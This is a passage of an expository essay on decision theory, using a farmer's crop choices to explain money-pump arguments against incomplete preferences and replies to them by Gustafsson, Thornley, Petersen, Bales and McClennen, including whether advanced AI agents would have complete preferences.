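An observer can use path dependence to find out which options an agent cannot rank. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2021) studies an agent that goes through a list, compares each item with its current choice, and keeps the current choice when it cannot compare the two. Mu works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could explain them. For example, if the farmer ends up with whichever of A and B comes first, she has no preference between them. If she ends up with A-plus whether it comes before or after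 A, she prefers A-plus to A.

### Gathering offers before deciding

The order would not matter if the farmer could collect all the offers before choosing, but she would need a way to choose among several that beat S. Masatlioglu and Ok give one in their strict model for finitely many options. The agent scores each option on several criteria, discards any that scores below the status quo on at least one criterion, and picks the remaining option with the highest total. If the farmer's criteria are her two forecasts, A and B tie at 14 and C totals 10, so she never picks C. If A-plus, which totals 16, replaced A, she would pick it over B.

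Adding up the two forecasts gives the same ranking as a single forecast with a 50 per cent chance of a wet season. If she gave the first forecast twice the weight of the second, she would choose A over B. Gathering the offers before choosing therefore stops whoever sets their order from influencing the choice, but the choice then depends on weights that the unanimity rule does not specify. In the model, an agent with no status quo uses the total alone, and its choices look like those of an agent with complete preferences. An agent with a status quo gives it up only for an option that is better on every criterion.

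Gathering offers before choosing also depends on the offers staying open. If the merchant with A won't wait, a farmer who insists on hearing every offer first may lose A and get nothing better.

### Flipping coins

A farmer who flips a coin at every offer she cannot rank can be exploited. Suppose a dealer offers to swap her wet-season crop for the dry-season one for free, but charges 1 to swap back, and repeats each offer until she accepts. Each swap takes two offers on average, so she pays a fee of 1 about once every four offers. The fees reduce the value of both crops equally, so the difference between them stays the same and the dealer can continue indefinitely.

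Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that systematically randomising between options an agent cannot compare can lead to a money pump of this general kind, and that the agent can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one option. Randomising does no harm when the agent is indifferent between the options. Mandler's *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009) similarly shows that an agent that trades freely among options it cannot rank may end up with an inferior outcome, which never happens if it trades only among options to which it is indifferent. Mandler also finds that one cannot tell from a single choice whether an agent is indifferent between options or unable to rank them.

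Randomising works better as part of a policy chosen in advance. *Why Not Subagents?* proposes such a policy for agents that do not know which offers will come. Suppose the farmer is equally likely to be offered B while holding A-minus or to be offered A while holding B. Under inertia she refuses in both cases and has even chances of A-minus and B, worth (6.5, 6.5). If she commits to accepting in both cases, she has even chances of B and A, worth (7, 7). If the first case is twice as likely as the second, she can flip a coin in the first and always accept in the second. Her chance of ending with B is still one third, but half of her chance of A-minus becomes a chance of A.

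The policy requires her to accept trades that are unfavorable under one of her forecasts at the time. It also requires her models to agree roughly on which offers are likely. The post concedes that if they disagree about this, there may be no odds that are favorable under all of them.

### Waiting

The farmer could also turn down a good offer in the hope of a better one. This makes sense only if accepting the first would rule out the second, since otherwise she could take the first and trade up. Suppose A is available now, and D = (12, 6) may be offered later, but only if her field is still unplanted. If the chance of D is r under both forecasts and she otherwise keeps the rent, waiting is worth (2 + 10r, 2 + 4r). Waiting is better than taking A under both forecasts if r is above 80 per cent, and worse under both if r is below 50 per cent. Between those values, waiting is better under one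 forecast and taking A is better under the other. If she waits and D never comes, she ends up with S, which is worse than A under both forecasts.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods in which some participants had to choose and others could pay a small cost to defer. Those who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. A model in which people have incomplete preferences and choose an option only when it is dominant explained their behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

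Deferring is different from keeping the status quo. A farmer who defers can still take the offer later, but one who keeps the status quo gives it up. Gerasimou (2015) models the two separately but derives both from one incomplete preference relation.

Waiting is most useful if the farmer will learn something in the meantime. Suppose A, B and C all stay open until the seasonal report arrives, which is right 90 per cent of the time. If she then plants the crop that suits the predicted weather, she gets 12 when the report is right and 2 when it is wrong. Waiting is therefore worth 11 on average under both forecasts, which is more than any of the three offers is worth now. Even if the delay reduced her payoff by up to 1, taking an offer immediately would not be better under either forecast. After the report, the same crop is best under both forecasts, so the order of the offers no longer matters.

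## The case that incomplete preferences can be exploited

Without inertia, the farmer may pick either option whenever her forecasts disagree. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that such an agent can know every offer in advance, reason carefully about where each one leads, and still have to pay for what it already has. He concludes that incomplete preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson's argument starts with the dealer's two swaps, which take the farmer from A = (10, 4) to B = (4, 10) and then to A-minus = (9, 3). He calls this decision tree the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang (1997). It is non-forcing, since the farmer can stop at B. But Gustafsson thinks that if she makes both swaps, she must have made a mistake, and the rest of his argument depends on where she made it.

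### Finding the mistake

Making both swaps violates what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept by refusing every offer. But the farmer makes the swaps one at a time, and neither goes against her preferences. According to the Principle of Rational Decomposition, an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are themselves irrational. So if the farmer's beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of her swaps was irrational. Gustafsson defends the principle by pointing out that people can only choose at particular moments. A rule that forbade the sequence but none of the choices in it could not keep anyone from completing it.

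Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample that fits the farmer. The first swap is better on her second forecast and the second swap is better on her first, but making both swaps is worse than making neither on both forecasts. Rabinowicz concludes that the sequence is irrational although neither swap is irrational on its own. Gustafsson objects that this assumes myopic choice. Rabinowicz then suggests an agent that looks ahead but wrongly expects to stop at B. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence still gives this agent no guidance at any moment.

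If one swap was a mistake, decision-tree separability implies that it was the first, because A is no longer available at the second square. The first swap is also the one the farmer would regret, because she gave up A, which she prefers to what she ended up with.

The argument so far covers only a farmer who goes on to pay the fee. The Principle of Future-Choice Independence extends it to one who stops at B. On this principle, whether a choice is rational can depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it actually does. A farmer who will pay the fee and one who will keep B may have the same beliefs and preferences when they make the first swap. In that case, if the swap is irrational for one, it is irrational for both.

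The farmer should therefore keep A from the start. Gustafsson argues that this holds even if she has a tie-breaking habit and is certain that she would keep B, because none of the premises is about her confidence in later choices. Her habit would help only if it were irrational to depart from it at the second square, and separability rules that out because B and A-minus are the only options left.

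He generalises the result into a rule called precautionary backward induction. The agent works out what it might rationally choose at each later square. It must then choose option Y over option X if X could lead to something worse than Y could, and Y could not lead to anything worse than X could. A farmer who follows this rule refuses the dealer's first swap, so the Single-Souring pump fails.

### The Dual-Souring pump

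The economist Peter Hammond described a tree, called the Dual-Souring Money Pump by Gustafsson, in which caution does not help. Let B-minus = (3, 9) be the dry-season crop with a fee of 1. At the first square, the farmer decides whether to face a choice between A-minus and B or a choice between A and B-minus. Either way, she may end up paying for a crop that she could have had for free. Precaution does not favor either option, since A-minus is worse than A but B-minus is worse than B.

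The dealer still cannot rely on a profit, because a farmer who starts with A might take B without a fee. That would leave the dealer in the same position as the Single-Souring pump did.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's forcing pump uses the farmer's caution against her. She holds A, and the dealer announces four offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the dealing, and refusing all four leaves her with A for free. The first offer is to pay 1 and keep her crop. The second is to pay 2 and keep it. The third is a free swap for B, and the fourth is a swap for B with a fee of 1. She works backwards from the fourth:

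| Offer | Result if she accepts | Possible results if she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B-minus = (3, 9) | A = (10, 4) | May accept or refuse |
| 3 | B = (4, 10) | A or B-minus | Accepts |
| 2 | A less 2 = (8, 2) | B | May accept or refuse |
| 1 | A-minus = (9, 3) | A less 2, or B | Accepts |

At the fourth offer, A is better under the first forecast and B-minus under the second. Neither choice is irrational, so she cannot rule out taking B-minus.

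If she accepts the third offer, she gets B for certain. If she refuses, she might end up with B-minus, which is worse than B under both forecasts, or with A, which she does not prefer to B. Refusing therefore risks a worse outcome with no chance of one she prefers, so precaution requires her to accept.

At the second offer, she knows that refusing leads to B. She is choosing between (8, 2) and (4, 10), which are unranked, so she might accept or refuse.

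At the first offer, she can have A-minus for certain. If she refuses, she might later pay 2 instead of 1, or she might get B, which she does not prefer to A-minus. Precaution requires her to accept, so she pays 1 to keep a crop that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

The fee can also be much larger. Suppose the first offer is to pay 8 and keep A, worth (2, −4), and the second is to pay 9 and keep A, worth (1, −5). The third is B with a fee of 4, worth (0, 6), and the fourth is B with a fee of 5, worth (−1, 5). The same reasoning applies at each square, so she pays 8 to keep a crop that her forecasts value at 10 and 4. Gustafsson adds that a dealer can make further rounds of offers before these and extract a ruinous sum, provided that small payments do not change the agent's preferences.

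### Trusting one's later choices

Reasoning backwards relies on the farmer choosing well at the fourth offer. But if refusing the first offer is a mistake, she has already made one by the time she faces the fourth, and she may have little reason to trust her own judgement. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem for cyclic preferences with the pump in which the dean first asks for $20 to leave the full professorship alone. At every square, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing, so the argument never relies on good judgement after a mistake.

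The Precaution pump does not have this structure, because refusing the second offer is not irrational and leads to another choice. Gustafsson shows that a weaker assumption is nevertheless enough. The farmer only has to remain rational, and trust herself to do so, at squares she can reach without making a mistake. The proof goes through the offers from last to first:

1. Suppose she could reach the fourth offer without a mistake. She might then take B-minus, so refusing the third offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.
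2. Suppose she could reach the third offer without a mistake. Refusing it must then be a mistake, so she would accept B. At the second offer she might therefore pay 2 instead, which makes refusing the first offer a mistake. This is another contradiction.
3. Suppose she could reach the second offer without a mistake. Refusing it must then be a mistake, so she would pay 2. But she should then have paid 1 at the first offer, so refusing that offer was a mistake.

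She therefore cannot refuse even the first offer without making a mistake.

### The premises and their weight

The full argument has ten premises:

- An agent must not knowingly pay for what it could have kept by refusing every offer (Unexploitability).
- It must not turn down an option and then choose a soured version of it at the next square (the Irrationality of Single Sourings).
- An irrational sequence of choices contains an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational (Rational Decomposition).
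- What is rational at a square depends only on what the agent can still reach from it (decision-tree separability).
- What is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later (Future-Choice Independence).
- The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at squares it can reach without a mistake (backward induction).
- A preferential gap survives some souring of at least one of the two options (Weak Insensitivity to Souring).
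- If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other (Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity).
- The series of offers is possible.
- Preferences that would force a mistake in any possible situation are irrational in every situation (Preferential Invulnerability).

The two premises about gaps are easy to grant for an agent with several models. If one model ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X, adding a flat fee to either option leaves the pair unranked, as long as the fee is smaller than both models' margins. Gustafsson treats the first premise as a stipulation, since a gap that closed at the slightest souring would work like indifference in practice. A harder case is a person who cannot compare existing with never having existed, because never having existed seems to have no soured version. He excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes an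 agent could face in a decision.

The ban on single sourings is more demanding than Unexploitability. At the third offer, precaution keeps the farmer from getting B-minus after she has turned down B. But she never held B, and refusing every offer would have given her A. If she ended with B-minus, she would have missed a gain, but she would not have paid for something she could have kept. An agent that wants only to avoid being exploited has no obvious reason to accept the ban, and without it Gustafsson's derivation of precaution does not cover the third offer.

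Unanimous preference also does not always require the farmer to take precautions. Suppose she thinks there is a probability r that she would take B-minus at the fourth offer. Refusing the third is then worth 10 − 7r under the first forecast and 4 + 5r under the second, compared with 4 and 10 for B. B is always better under the second forecast, but it is better under the first only if r is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Similarly, paying 1 at the first offer is better under both forecasts only if she thinks it more than 87.5 per cent likely that she would otherwise pay 2. If she thinks both choices are equally likely at each later square, her preferences allow her to refuse.

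Gustafsson's rule nonetheless requires her to accept, however unlikely the bad outcome is. If two options are exactly equal in value, a small risk attached to one is a good reason to take the other. The farmer's options are not equal, and a small risk of losing 1 does not outweigh a difference of 6 under one of her forecasts. But Gustafsson does not derive precaution from expected values, so anyone who rejects it must say which of Rational Decomposition, Future-Choice Independence, the ban on single sourings and separability is false. Critics most often reject separability, which the argument needs both to place the mistake at the first swap and to keep both choices open at the fourth offer.

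Preferential Invulnerability makes the dealer's unusual offers relevant to everyday life. Its rationale is that a person's rationality should not depend on luck, so it does not matter how unlikely the farmer is to meet such a dealer. Gustafsson does not argue that incomplete preferences usually have bad effects. The online post *there are no coherence theorems* distinguishes two conclusions people draw from money pumps. Philosophers usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, while writers on AI safety often conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The Precaution pump supports the first conclusion. A machine could keep its incomplete preferences indefinitely if nobody ever made it offers like these. The post also stresses that such conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

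### The same four offers under inertia

An inertial farmer who starts with A refuses all four offers. Paying 1 or 2 would leave her worse off under both forecasts, and neither B nor B-minus beats A under both. She also refuses them all if she looks ahead, because she knows she would keep A at the fourth offer, so refusing the third leads to A rather than B-minus. Refusing the first and second offers also leads to A, which she prefers to paying.

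The pump fails because she denies that both choices are rationally permitted at the fourth offer. To deny this, she must treat inertia as a requirement of rationality. If it were only a habit, Gustafsson's reply about tie-breakers would apply, and taking B-minus would still be permitted. She must therefore hold that swapping A for B-minus would be a mistake, even though she does not prefer A to B-minus.

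She must also accept that someone with the same forecasts and values may have to make the opposite choice. A neighbour who starts with B-minus and is offered A must refuse it. The rational choice then depends on what each of them will have if she does nothing, as well as on how she ranks the crops. Gustafsson assumes that only an agent's preferences among the options still available should guide its choice. The inertial farmer rejects that assumption, but she does not have to remember earlier offers, because her present situation determines what she will have if she refuses.

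The farmer could try to avoid this conclusion by treating "A, which I kept" and "A, which I bought" as different outcomes. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only when it is rational to care about them, since otherwise any pattern of choices could pass as consistent. So she would have to value keeping a crop for its own sake. Her preferences would then change with her possessions, as in the account of the status quo that Mandler rejects.

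Her protection also depends on starting with A. Suppose that she starts with the rent, S = (2, 2), that the first three offers are unchanged, and that the last stage lets her choose between A and B-minus for free. If she accepts the first offer that beats the rent under both forecasts, she takes A-minus at once. She is better off than before, as the no-drain proof guarantees, but she has missed A, which she could have had by waiting.

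### What completeness demands

Gustafsson treats preferences as dispositions, in response to the worry that completeness is an impossible standard because nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. On his account, to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X above Y in one's mind if one compares them. A person does not need to store all these rankings in advance, just as a pocket calculator does not store every sum but uses a short procedure to add numbers when someone enters them.

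This deals with the worry about memory, but it does less for someone who compares two options and still cannot rank them. The farmer already has a short procedure. She works out the expected values under both forecasts and checks whether they agree on which option is better. This leaves A and B unranked. Averaging the two forecasts would be just as easy and would make her preferences complete, but it requires weights that unanimity does not supply. The psychologists' paper *Choices without preferences* finds completeness neither compelling as a norm nor plausible as a description of people. If Gustafsson is right, the threat of exploitation gives her a reason to adopt some set of weights, but not a reason to choose any particular set.

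### Incomplete or indeterminate

A person who cannot rank two options may have indeterminate preferences rather than incomplete ones. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses someone who is choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer and does not want to judge either career at least as preferred as the other. If her preferences are incomplete, neither career is at least as preferred as the other. If they are indeterminate, she may have a complete ranking, but it is unsettled which one, much as it can be unsettled whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

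Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete, even if they may be indeterminate. An agent with incomplete preferences can regard A as at least as good as B, and B as at least as good as C, without ranking A against C. It then has no preference between A and C that would force it to make the trade that completes a cycle. If an agent's preferences are complete but indeterminate, every one of its candidate rankings compares A with C.

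The two readings also give different results for the Precaution pump. Suppose the farmer's preferences are indeterminate, and each forecast represents one candidate for her true ranking. If the first forecast gives her true ranking, she would keep A at the fourth offer, so she refuses all four. If the second does, she would accept B at the third offer, so she refuses the first two. On every forecast between them, she also ends with A or B and never pays. She therefore refuses the first offer on every candidate ranking, and the dealer cannot charge her for keeping A.

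She can still do badly if she acts on different rankings at different squares. She might follow the first forecast when she refuses B at the third offer, and the second forecast when she accepts B-minus at the fourth. She would then pay 1 for a crop the dealer had just offered her for free.

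## The reply that the agent should remember what it turned down

The farmer who refuses B at the third offer and takes B-minus at the fourth could avoid her mistake by remembering what she refused. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalizes this idea into the rule that an agent must never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

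Suppose the farmer accepts the first of the dealer's two swaps and gives up A = (10, 4) for B = (4, 10). She has turned down A, which she prefers to A-minus = (9, 3), so the rule forbids her to accept A-minus and she keeps B. The rule also blocks the Precaution pump. After refusing B she cannot take B-minus, and after refusing to pay 1 she cannot pay 2, so refusing the first offer leads only to A or B. A is better than A-minus and B is no worse, so even by Gustafsson's precautionary reasoning she should not pay.

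### Why the rule never works against her preferences

The rule would be much less attractive if it sometimes made her take one option when she preferred another. Thornley argues that it never does, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can predict her later choices by backward induction.

Suppose she gives up X at the first square and then faces a choice between Y and Z. The rule would work against her preferences if it forbade Y and left her with Z, although she prefers Y to Z. It forbids Y only if she prefers X to Y. Writing ≻ for strict preference, this gives

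X ≻ Y ≻ Z,

and therefore X ≻ Z by transitivity. Both options at the second square would then be worse than X. She would have foreseen this and taken X, so she would never have reached the second square.

In this proof, transitivity ensures that whenever the rule forbids an option, it also forbids everything worse, so it never permits an option the agent likes less than one it forbids. Her foresight guarantees that at least one option is still permitted. In a longer tree with no chance events, she can set out for any outcome that no other outcome in the tree beats, and a finite tree always has one. Nothing she gives up along the way beats that outcome, so she may still choose it when she gets there.

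The rule depends only on what she has already turned down, so she also needs to look ahead. When she can take A-minus now or wait for a choice between A and B, she has not yet turned anything down, so the rule does not exclude A-minus. To avoid it, she has to notice that she can still get A by waiting.

### A rule for whole plans

Sami Petersen combines looking back with looking ahead in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on strong maximality, a rule for single choices. Bradley (2015) proposed strong maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete.

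Ordinary maximality permits any option that no other available option beats. Strong maximality removes the beaten options, then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one, and so on. Suppose a buyer is indifferent between the first and second merchants' seed, prefers the third's to the second's, and cannot compare the third's with the first's. Ordinary maximality permits the first merchant's seed, but strong maximality excludes it. Bradley shows that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning they contain no cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. The two rules permit the same options when preferences are fully transitive, as the farmer's are.

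Let M(n) be the set of strongly maximal plans among those the agent can still follow at square n. Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a plan p at n if

(a) p ∈ M(n), and

(b) there is no earlier square m, and no plan q available at m, such that q ≻ p at m.

In (b), p includes the steps that led from m to n. Condition (a) requires the plan to be acceptable among those that remain, and (b) requires that the agent never passed up a better one. Petersen describes (b) as a partial tie-breaker because it only narrows down the plans that satisfy (a).

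Hammond's tree, in which caution did not help the farmer, illustrates the rule. She can go left and then choose between A-minus and B, or go right and then choose between A and B-minus = (3, 9).

| Where she is | What she can still get | Passes (a) | Passes (a) and (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, A-minus, B, B-minus | A, B | A, B |
| After going left | A-minus, B | A-minus, B | B |
| After going right | A, B-minus | A, B-minus | A |

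She never pays the fee. If she goes left, she keeps B, because A beat A-minus at the start. If she goes right, she keeps A, because B beat B-minus.

The third column shows why maximality needs condition (b). After going left, she compares only A-minus and B, and both are acceptable. If A were still available, A-minus would be unacceptable and B would remain acceptable. Backward induction does not rule out A-minus because it compares only the options still available at each square. Petersen also considers a refinement by Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent solves the tree once for every way of settling an unranked choice and then compares the solutions. He proves that even with this refinement, strong maximality does not guarantee that the agent avoids a dominated outcome, whereas Dynamic Strong Maximality does.

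### What the results guarantee

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable.

An agent needs very little to be unexploitable in this sense. When there are no chance events, even a myopic agent is unexploitable if it follows strong maximality and has Suzumura-consistent preferences. Its preferences can compel it to trade only for something it strictly prefers, and such trades cannot drain it, just as they cannot drain an inertial agent. In the Precaution pump, a principle of caution added to the farmer's preferences compels her to pay, so the pump does not contradict this result.

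Opportunism requires condition (b). Under certainty, a naive agent that applies Dynamic Strong Maximality can reconsider its plan at every square, and any plan it accepts at the start will remain acceptable. Any continuation it accepts later is also one it would have accepted at the start. The outcomes it can reach are exactly those that are strongly maximal in the whole tree. A sophisticated agent that applies the rule also ends with one of these outcomes.

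Petersen extends the result for naive choice to trees with chance events, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition fails in some versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, a predictor puts money in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing the money. Petersen's result for sophisticated choice covers such cases too. He also argues that the rule need not make the agent's preferences complete, though others dispute this.

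The results about chance events assume that the agent has precise probabilities, so all its gaps come from its values. The farmer's gaps come from her forecasts, but part of the reasoning still applies if she updates each forecast by Bayes' rule. Suppose she is following a plan that no other plan beats, and she receives a report that was possible under both forecasts. If some other continuation were now better under both forecasts, her original plan with that one change would have been better under both from the start. Since no plan beat hers, no such continuation exists, and she can continue with her plan.

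Chance events make it harder to say what she has to remember. Suppose that before she plants, she will get a weather report that is right 60 per cent of the time in both wet and dry seasons. Whatever it predicts, her forecasts will still disagree about A and B. Always planting the crop that suits the prediction is worth 8 under both forecasts, and always planting the other crop is worth 6. But if she always plants the other crop, she has not turned anything down, so a rule about refused options does not stop her.

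Comparing whole plans at the start rules out doing the opposite. But after a report of wet weather, planting B is also part of the plan to plant B regardless of the report. That plan is worth (4, 10), and no other plan dominates it. To be sure she avoids the dominated plan, the farmer has to remember both what she refused and which plan she was following.

### Why should a refused crop matter now?

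Thornley and Petersen both reject decision-tree separability, because they let the farmer's choice depend on an option she can no longer choose. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats the refused crop as a sunk cost, a loss she can no longer undo.

She might reply that she should keep B because she should assume her earlier choice was rational, and swapping A for B was rational only if she now keeps B. Gustafsson asks why, at the second square, she should care whether her first choice was rational. Keeping B would not give her back A.

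He also discusses a similar rule, which he calls the Conservative Approach. Under this rule, an agent that has adopted a plan keeps to it unless it prefers to depart from it. Thornley's rule is less restrictive, because it lets the agent switch to any option that isn't less preferred than one it refused. Gustafsson's objection applies to both rules. At the start, the farmer's only reason to rule out ending with A-minus was that she could have A instead, and she no longer has that reason once A is unavailable.

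The dependence on the past can look odd, as the two bets on a coin of unknown bias show. Together the bets pay 5 for certain. If the farmer refuses the first, she turns down that certain gain, so Thornley's rule requires her to accept the second. A neighbour with the same models who was never offered the first bet may refuse the second, even though both face the same choice with the same possible payoffs.

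Defenders of the rule can point out that it differs from the usual sunk-cost mistake. Someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive does something they would rather not do. The farmer never has to do that, because her past refusals settle only choices that her preferences leave open, and she has to settle those somehow. Gustafsson accepts that the Conservative Approach never makes an agent choose against its preferences. But this shows only that she can follow the rule at the second square without going against her preferences, not that she has a reason to follow it there.

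The economist Mark Machina offered an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat that she cannot divide between her two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just choose one of them. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers giving the treat to Abigail over giving it to Benjamin. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving the treat to the child who won a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to the child who lost. The farmer could similarly say that she dislikes being money-pumped, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that for its own sake.

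An agent can remember every refusal and still judge that none of them matters now, so some critics overstate their case when they complain that separability assumes an agent without a memory. Gustafsson makes the same point in an online exchange with Thornley, saying that his objection has nothing to do with how good the agent's memory is.

In practice, an agent needs some memory to follow the rule, but not much. If the farmer has refused both A and A-minus, she only needs to remember A, because anything worse than A-minus is also worse than A. Thornley suggests that advanced artificial agents might remember their past decisions better than people do, which would make the rule easier for them to follow.

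### Being rational and avoiding losses

Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley disputes the prediction that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Thornley is willing to grant that an agent may have no reason to reject A-minus at the second square. He needs only the possibility that advanced agents will reject it anyway. To rule this out, his opponents would have to show that such agents' choices never depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach, which Thornley finds implausible.

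Gustafsson objects that an agent can also avoid these pumps by having complete preferences, so the wish to avoid them cannot by itself justify the memory rule. Thornley answers that the prediction he is attacking depends on completeness being the only way to avoid the pumps. If there are two ways, we cannot infer which one an agent will use.

A commenter on Thornley's post adds that filling the gaps by ranking every pair of options may take far more thought, and that an agent that ranks them arbitrarily to save effort may end up with intransitive preferences, which a dealer could exploit.

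Gustafsson holds that agents' certainty about their own tie-breaking rule does not make the first swap rational. How much weight to give this answer also depends on which of the two questions we are asking. If the farmer reliably follows the memory rule, the dealer never collects a fee, so her habit is enough to protect her. Whether she is rational still depends on whether separability is true.

### Offers she did not expect

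Thornley assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance, since otherwise it could blame its losses on ignorance instead of its preferences. The memory rule still gives some protection against surprise offers. If the farmer swaps A for B and the dealer then unexpectedly offers A-minus for B, she only has to remember that she gave up A in order to refuse.

Without foresight, however, the rule can forbid every option. Suppose she swaps A for B, the seed turns out to be spoiled, and the dealer will replace it only with A-minus or with A for a fee of 2, which is worth (8, 2). She has to take one of them, but the rule forbids both because she turned down A and prefers it to either. The rule therefore needs a fallback for such cases. The natural one is to ignore her refusal of A and choose the better option, which is A-minus.

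Petersen proposes an extension for agents that discover new parts of the tree as they go. These agents avoid picking anything worse than an option they knew they could have had, but they ignore options they would have discovered on paths they did not take. Suppose the farmer keeps A because she thinks that swapping would only get her B. She then learns that everyone who swapped could choose between B and A-plus = (11, 5). She has missed a gain under both forecasts, and remembering what she turned down would not have helped. Completeness would not have protected her either, because with a single forecast that gave a wet season a 50 per cent chance, she would have valued A and B equally at 7 and might have made the same choice.

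The memory rule also gives weaker protection than inertia in one respect. Suppose someone offers the farmer a crop worth (0, 5) in exchange for A. Under inertia, she must refuse. Under the memory rule, she may accept, because the new crop is worth more than A under the second forecast, even though she loses 10 under the first. The memory rule prevents her from ending up worse off under every forecast, but she can still end up much worse off under one.

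But an agent that compares whole plans can secure gains that an inertial agent misses. An inertial farmer refuses both bets on the coin, while one who follows Dynamic Strong Maximality accepts at least one. If she starts with the rent and knows that she will be offered A-minus first and A later, she waits for A instead of taking A-minus.

### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

The memory rule matters to the prediction about artificial agents only if such agents will avoid exploitation. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the case that they will. The argument is that developers will work hard to make AI systems capable, the most capable systems will survive competition, and AI may help to improve later systems. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these processes should remove exploitability.

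Bales thinks the pressure is real but unlikely to produce full immunity, because the benefits are smaller than they seem. A weakness does harm only if someone exploits it, and that person must know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to make the right offers. If the weakness concerns a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs access to the mineral. People also usually take advantage of one another through fraud, threats or better information, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences is still vulnerable to all of these.

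Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort spent on it could instead go into, say, improving the system's understanding of financial markets. Exact expected-utility maximisation is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, though the agent can use a coarser description or an approximation. And an AI that designs its successor may not want to correct its own preferences in the successor. In Bales's example, a system with cyclic preferences would have to give its successor a ranking that the system itself does not accept.

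The same can happen with incomplete preferences. If the farmer hired a manager who used only her first forecast, the manager would pay up to 6 to exchange B for A. Under her second forecast, that exchange is a loss even before the fee, so she may not want such a manager.

Bales also points to institutions that do well under competition without being immune. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Two of three directors may prefer X to Y, a different two may prefer Y to Z, and another two may prefer Z to X. Bales concludes that AI systems will probably come closer to immunity than they otherwise would have, especially in common situations or where exploitation is a serious risk.

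Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves. Bales notes the disagreement with Thornley but does not argue the point. The wider argument about drawbacks and benefits also applies to the memory rule. Keeping a list of refused options takes little effort, but it is useful only if someone makes the kind of offers it guards against. If such offers are rare enough, an advanced AI could have gaps in its preferences, lack the memory rule, and still do well.

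## The reply that the agent should make a plan and keep to it

A farmer who chooses a whole plan at the start and carries it out does not have to keep track of what she has refused. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent can avoid dominated plans, but it may have to follow its plan when it would rather do something else.

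### McClennen and Gauthier on commitment

McClennen was concerned with agents that do not maximise expected utility. The plan such an agent likes best at the start may not be the one it likes best later, and the chapter *Connections* presents resolute choice as a solution to this problem of dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser instead predicts its later choices and plans around them, but this can leave it worse off. The chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) describes an entrepreneur who offers to act on the agent's behalf for a modest fee. A sophisticated agent will sometimes accept, even though it would have done better by acting for itself, however events turned out.

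A resolute agent, which makes a plan and keeps to it, avoids paying the fee. *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (Jaffray, 1999) quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between an agent's present self and its future selves.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* points out that writers on AI alignment discuss an informal version of the idea, called "updatelessness". An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its original beliefs. Its actions under that policy may depend on news, as when it plants whichever crop suits the weather report, but it never switches to another policy because of the news. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan that it actually adopted, whereas alignment writers usually expect an updateless agent to follow its policy even if it never resolved to do so.

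David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) defends commitment with an example adapted from Hume. Two neighbours have crops that ripen at different times, and both would gain by harvesting together. The one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, and so has nothing to gain by returning the other's help. The other is a good judge of sincerity and will help only in return for a sincere promise. If the first neighbour always does whatever is best from each moment on, they cannot sincerely promise to return the help, and have to harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that a way of deliberating should be judged by everything it makes possible, including promises, and not only by the actions it recommends.

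Gauthier thinks that people should honour a commitment only if they can expect to end up at least as well off as if they had made none. A person who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something worth that much to them should pay, even after learning that the seller would have taken $50. Threats normally fail this test, because carrying out a failed threat leaves the person who made it worse off than if they had made no threat.

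### Six ways of being resolute

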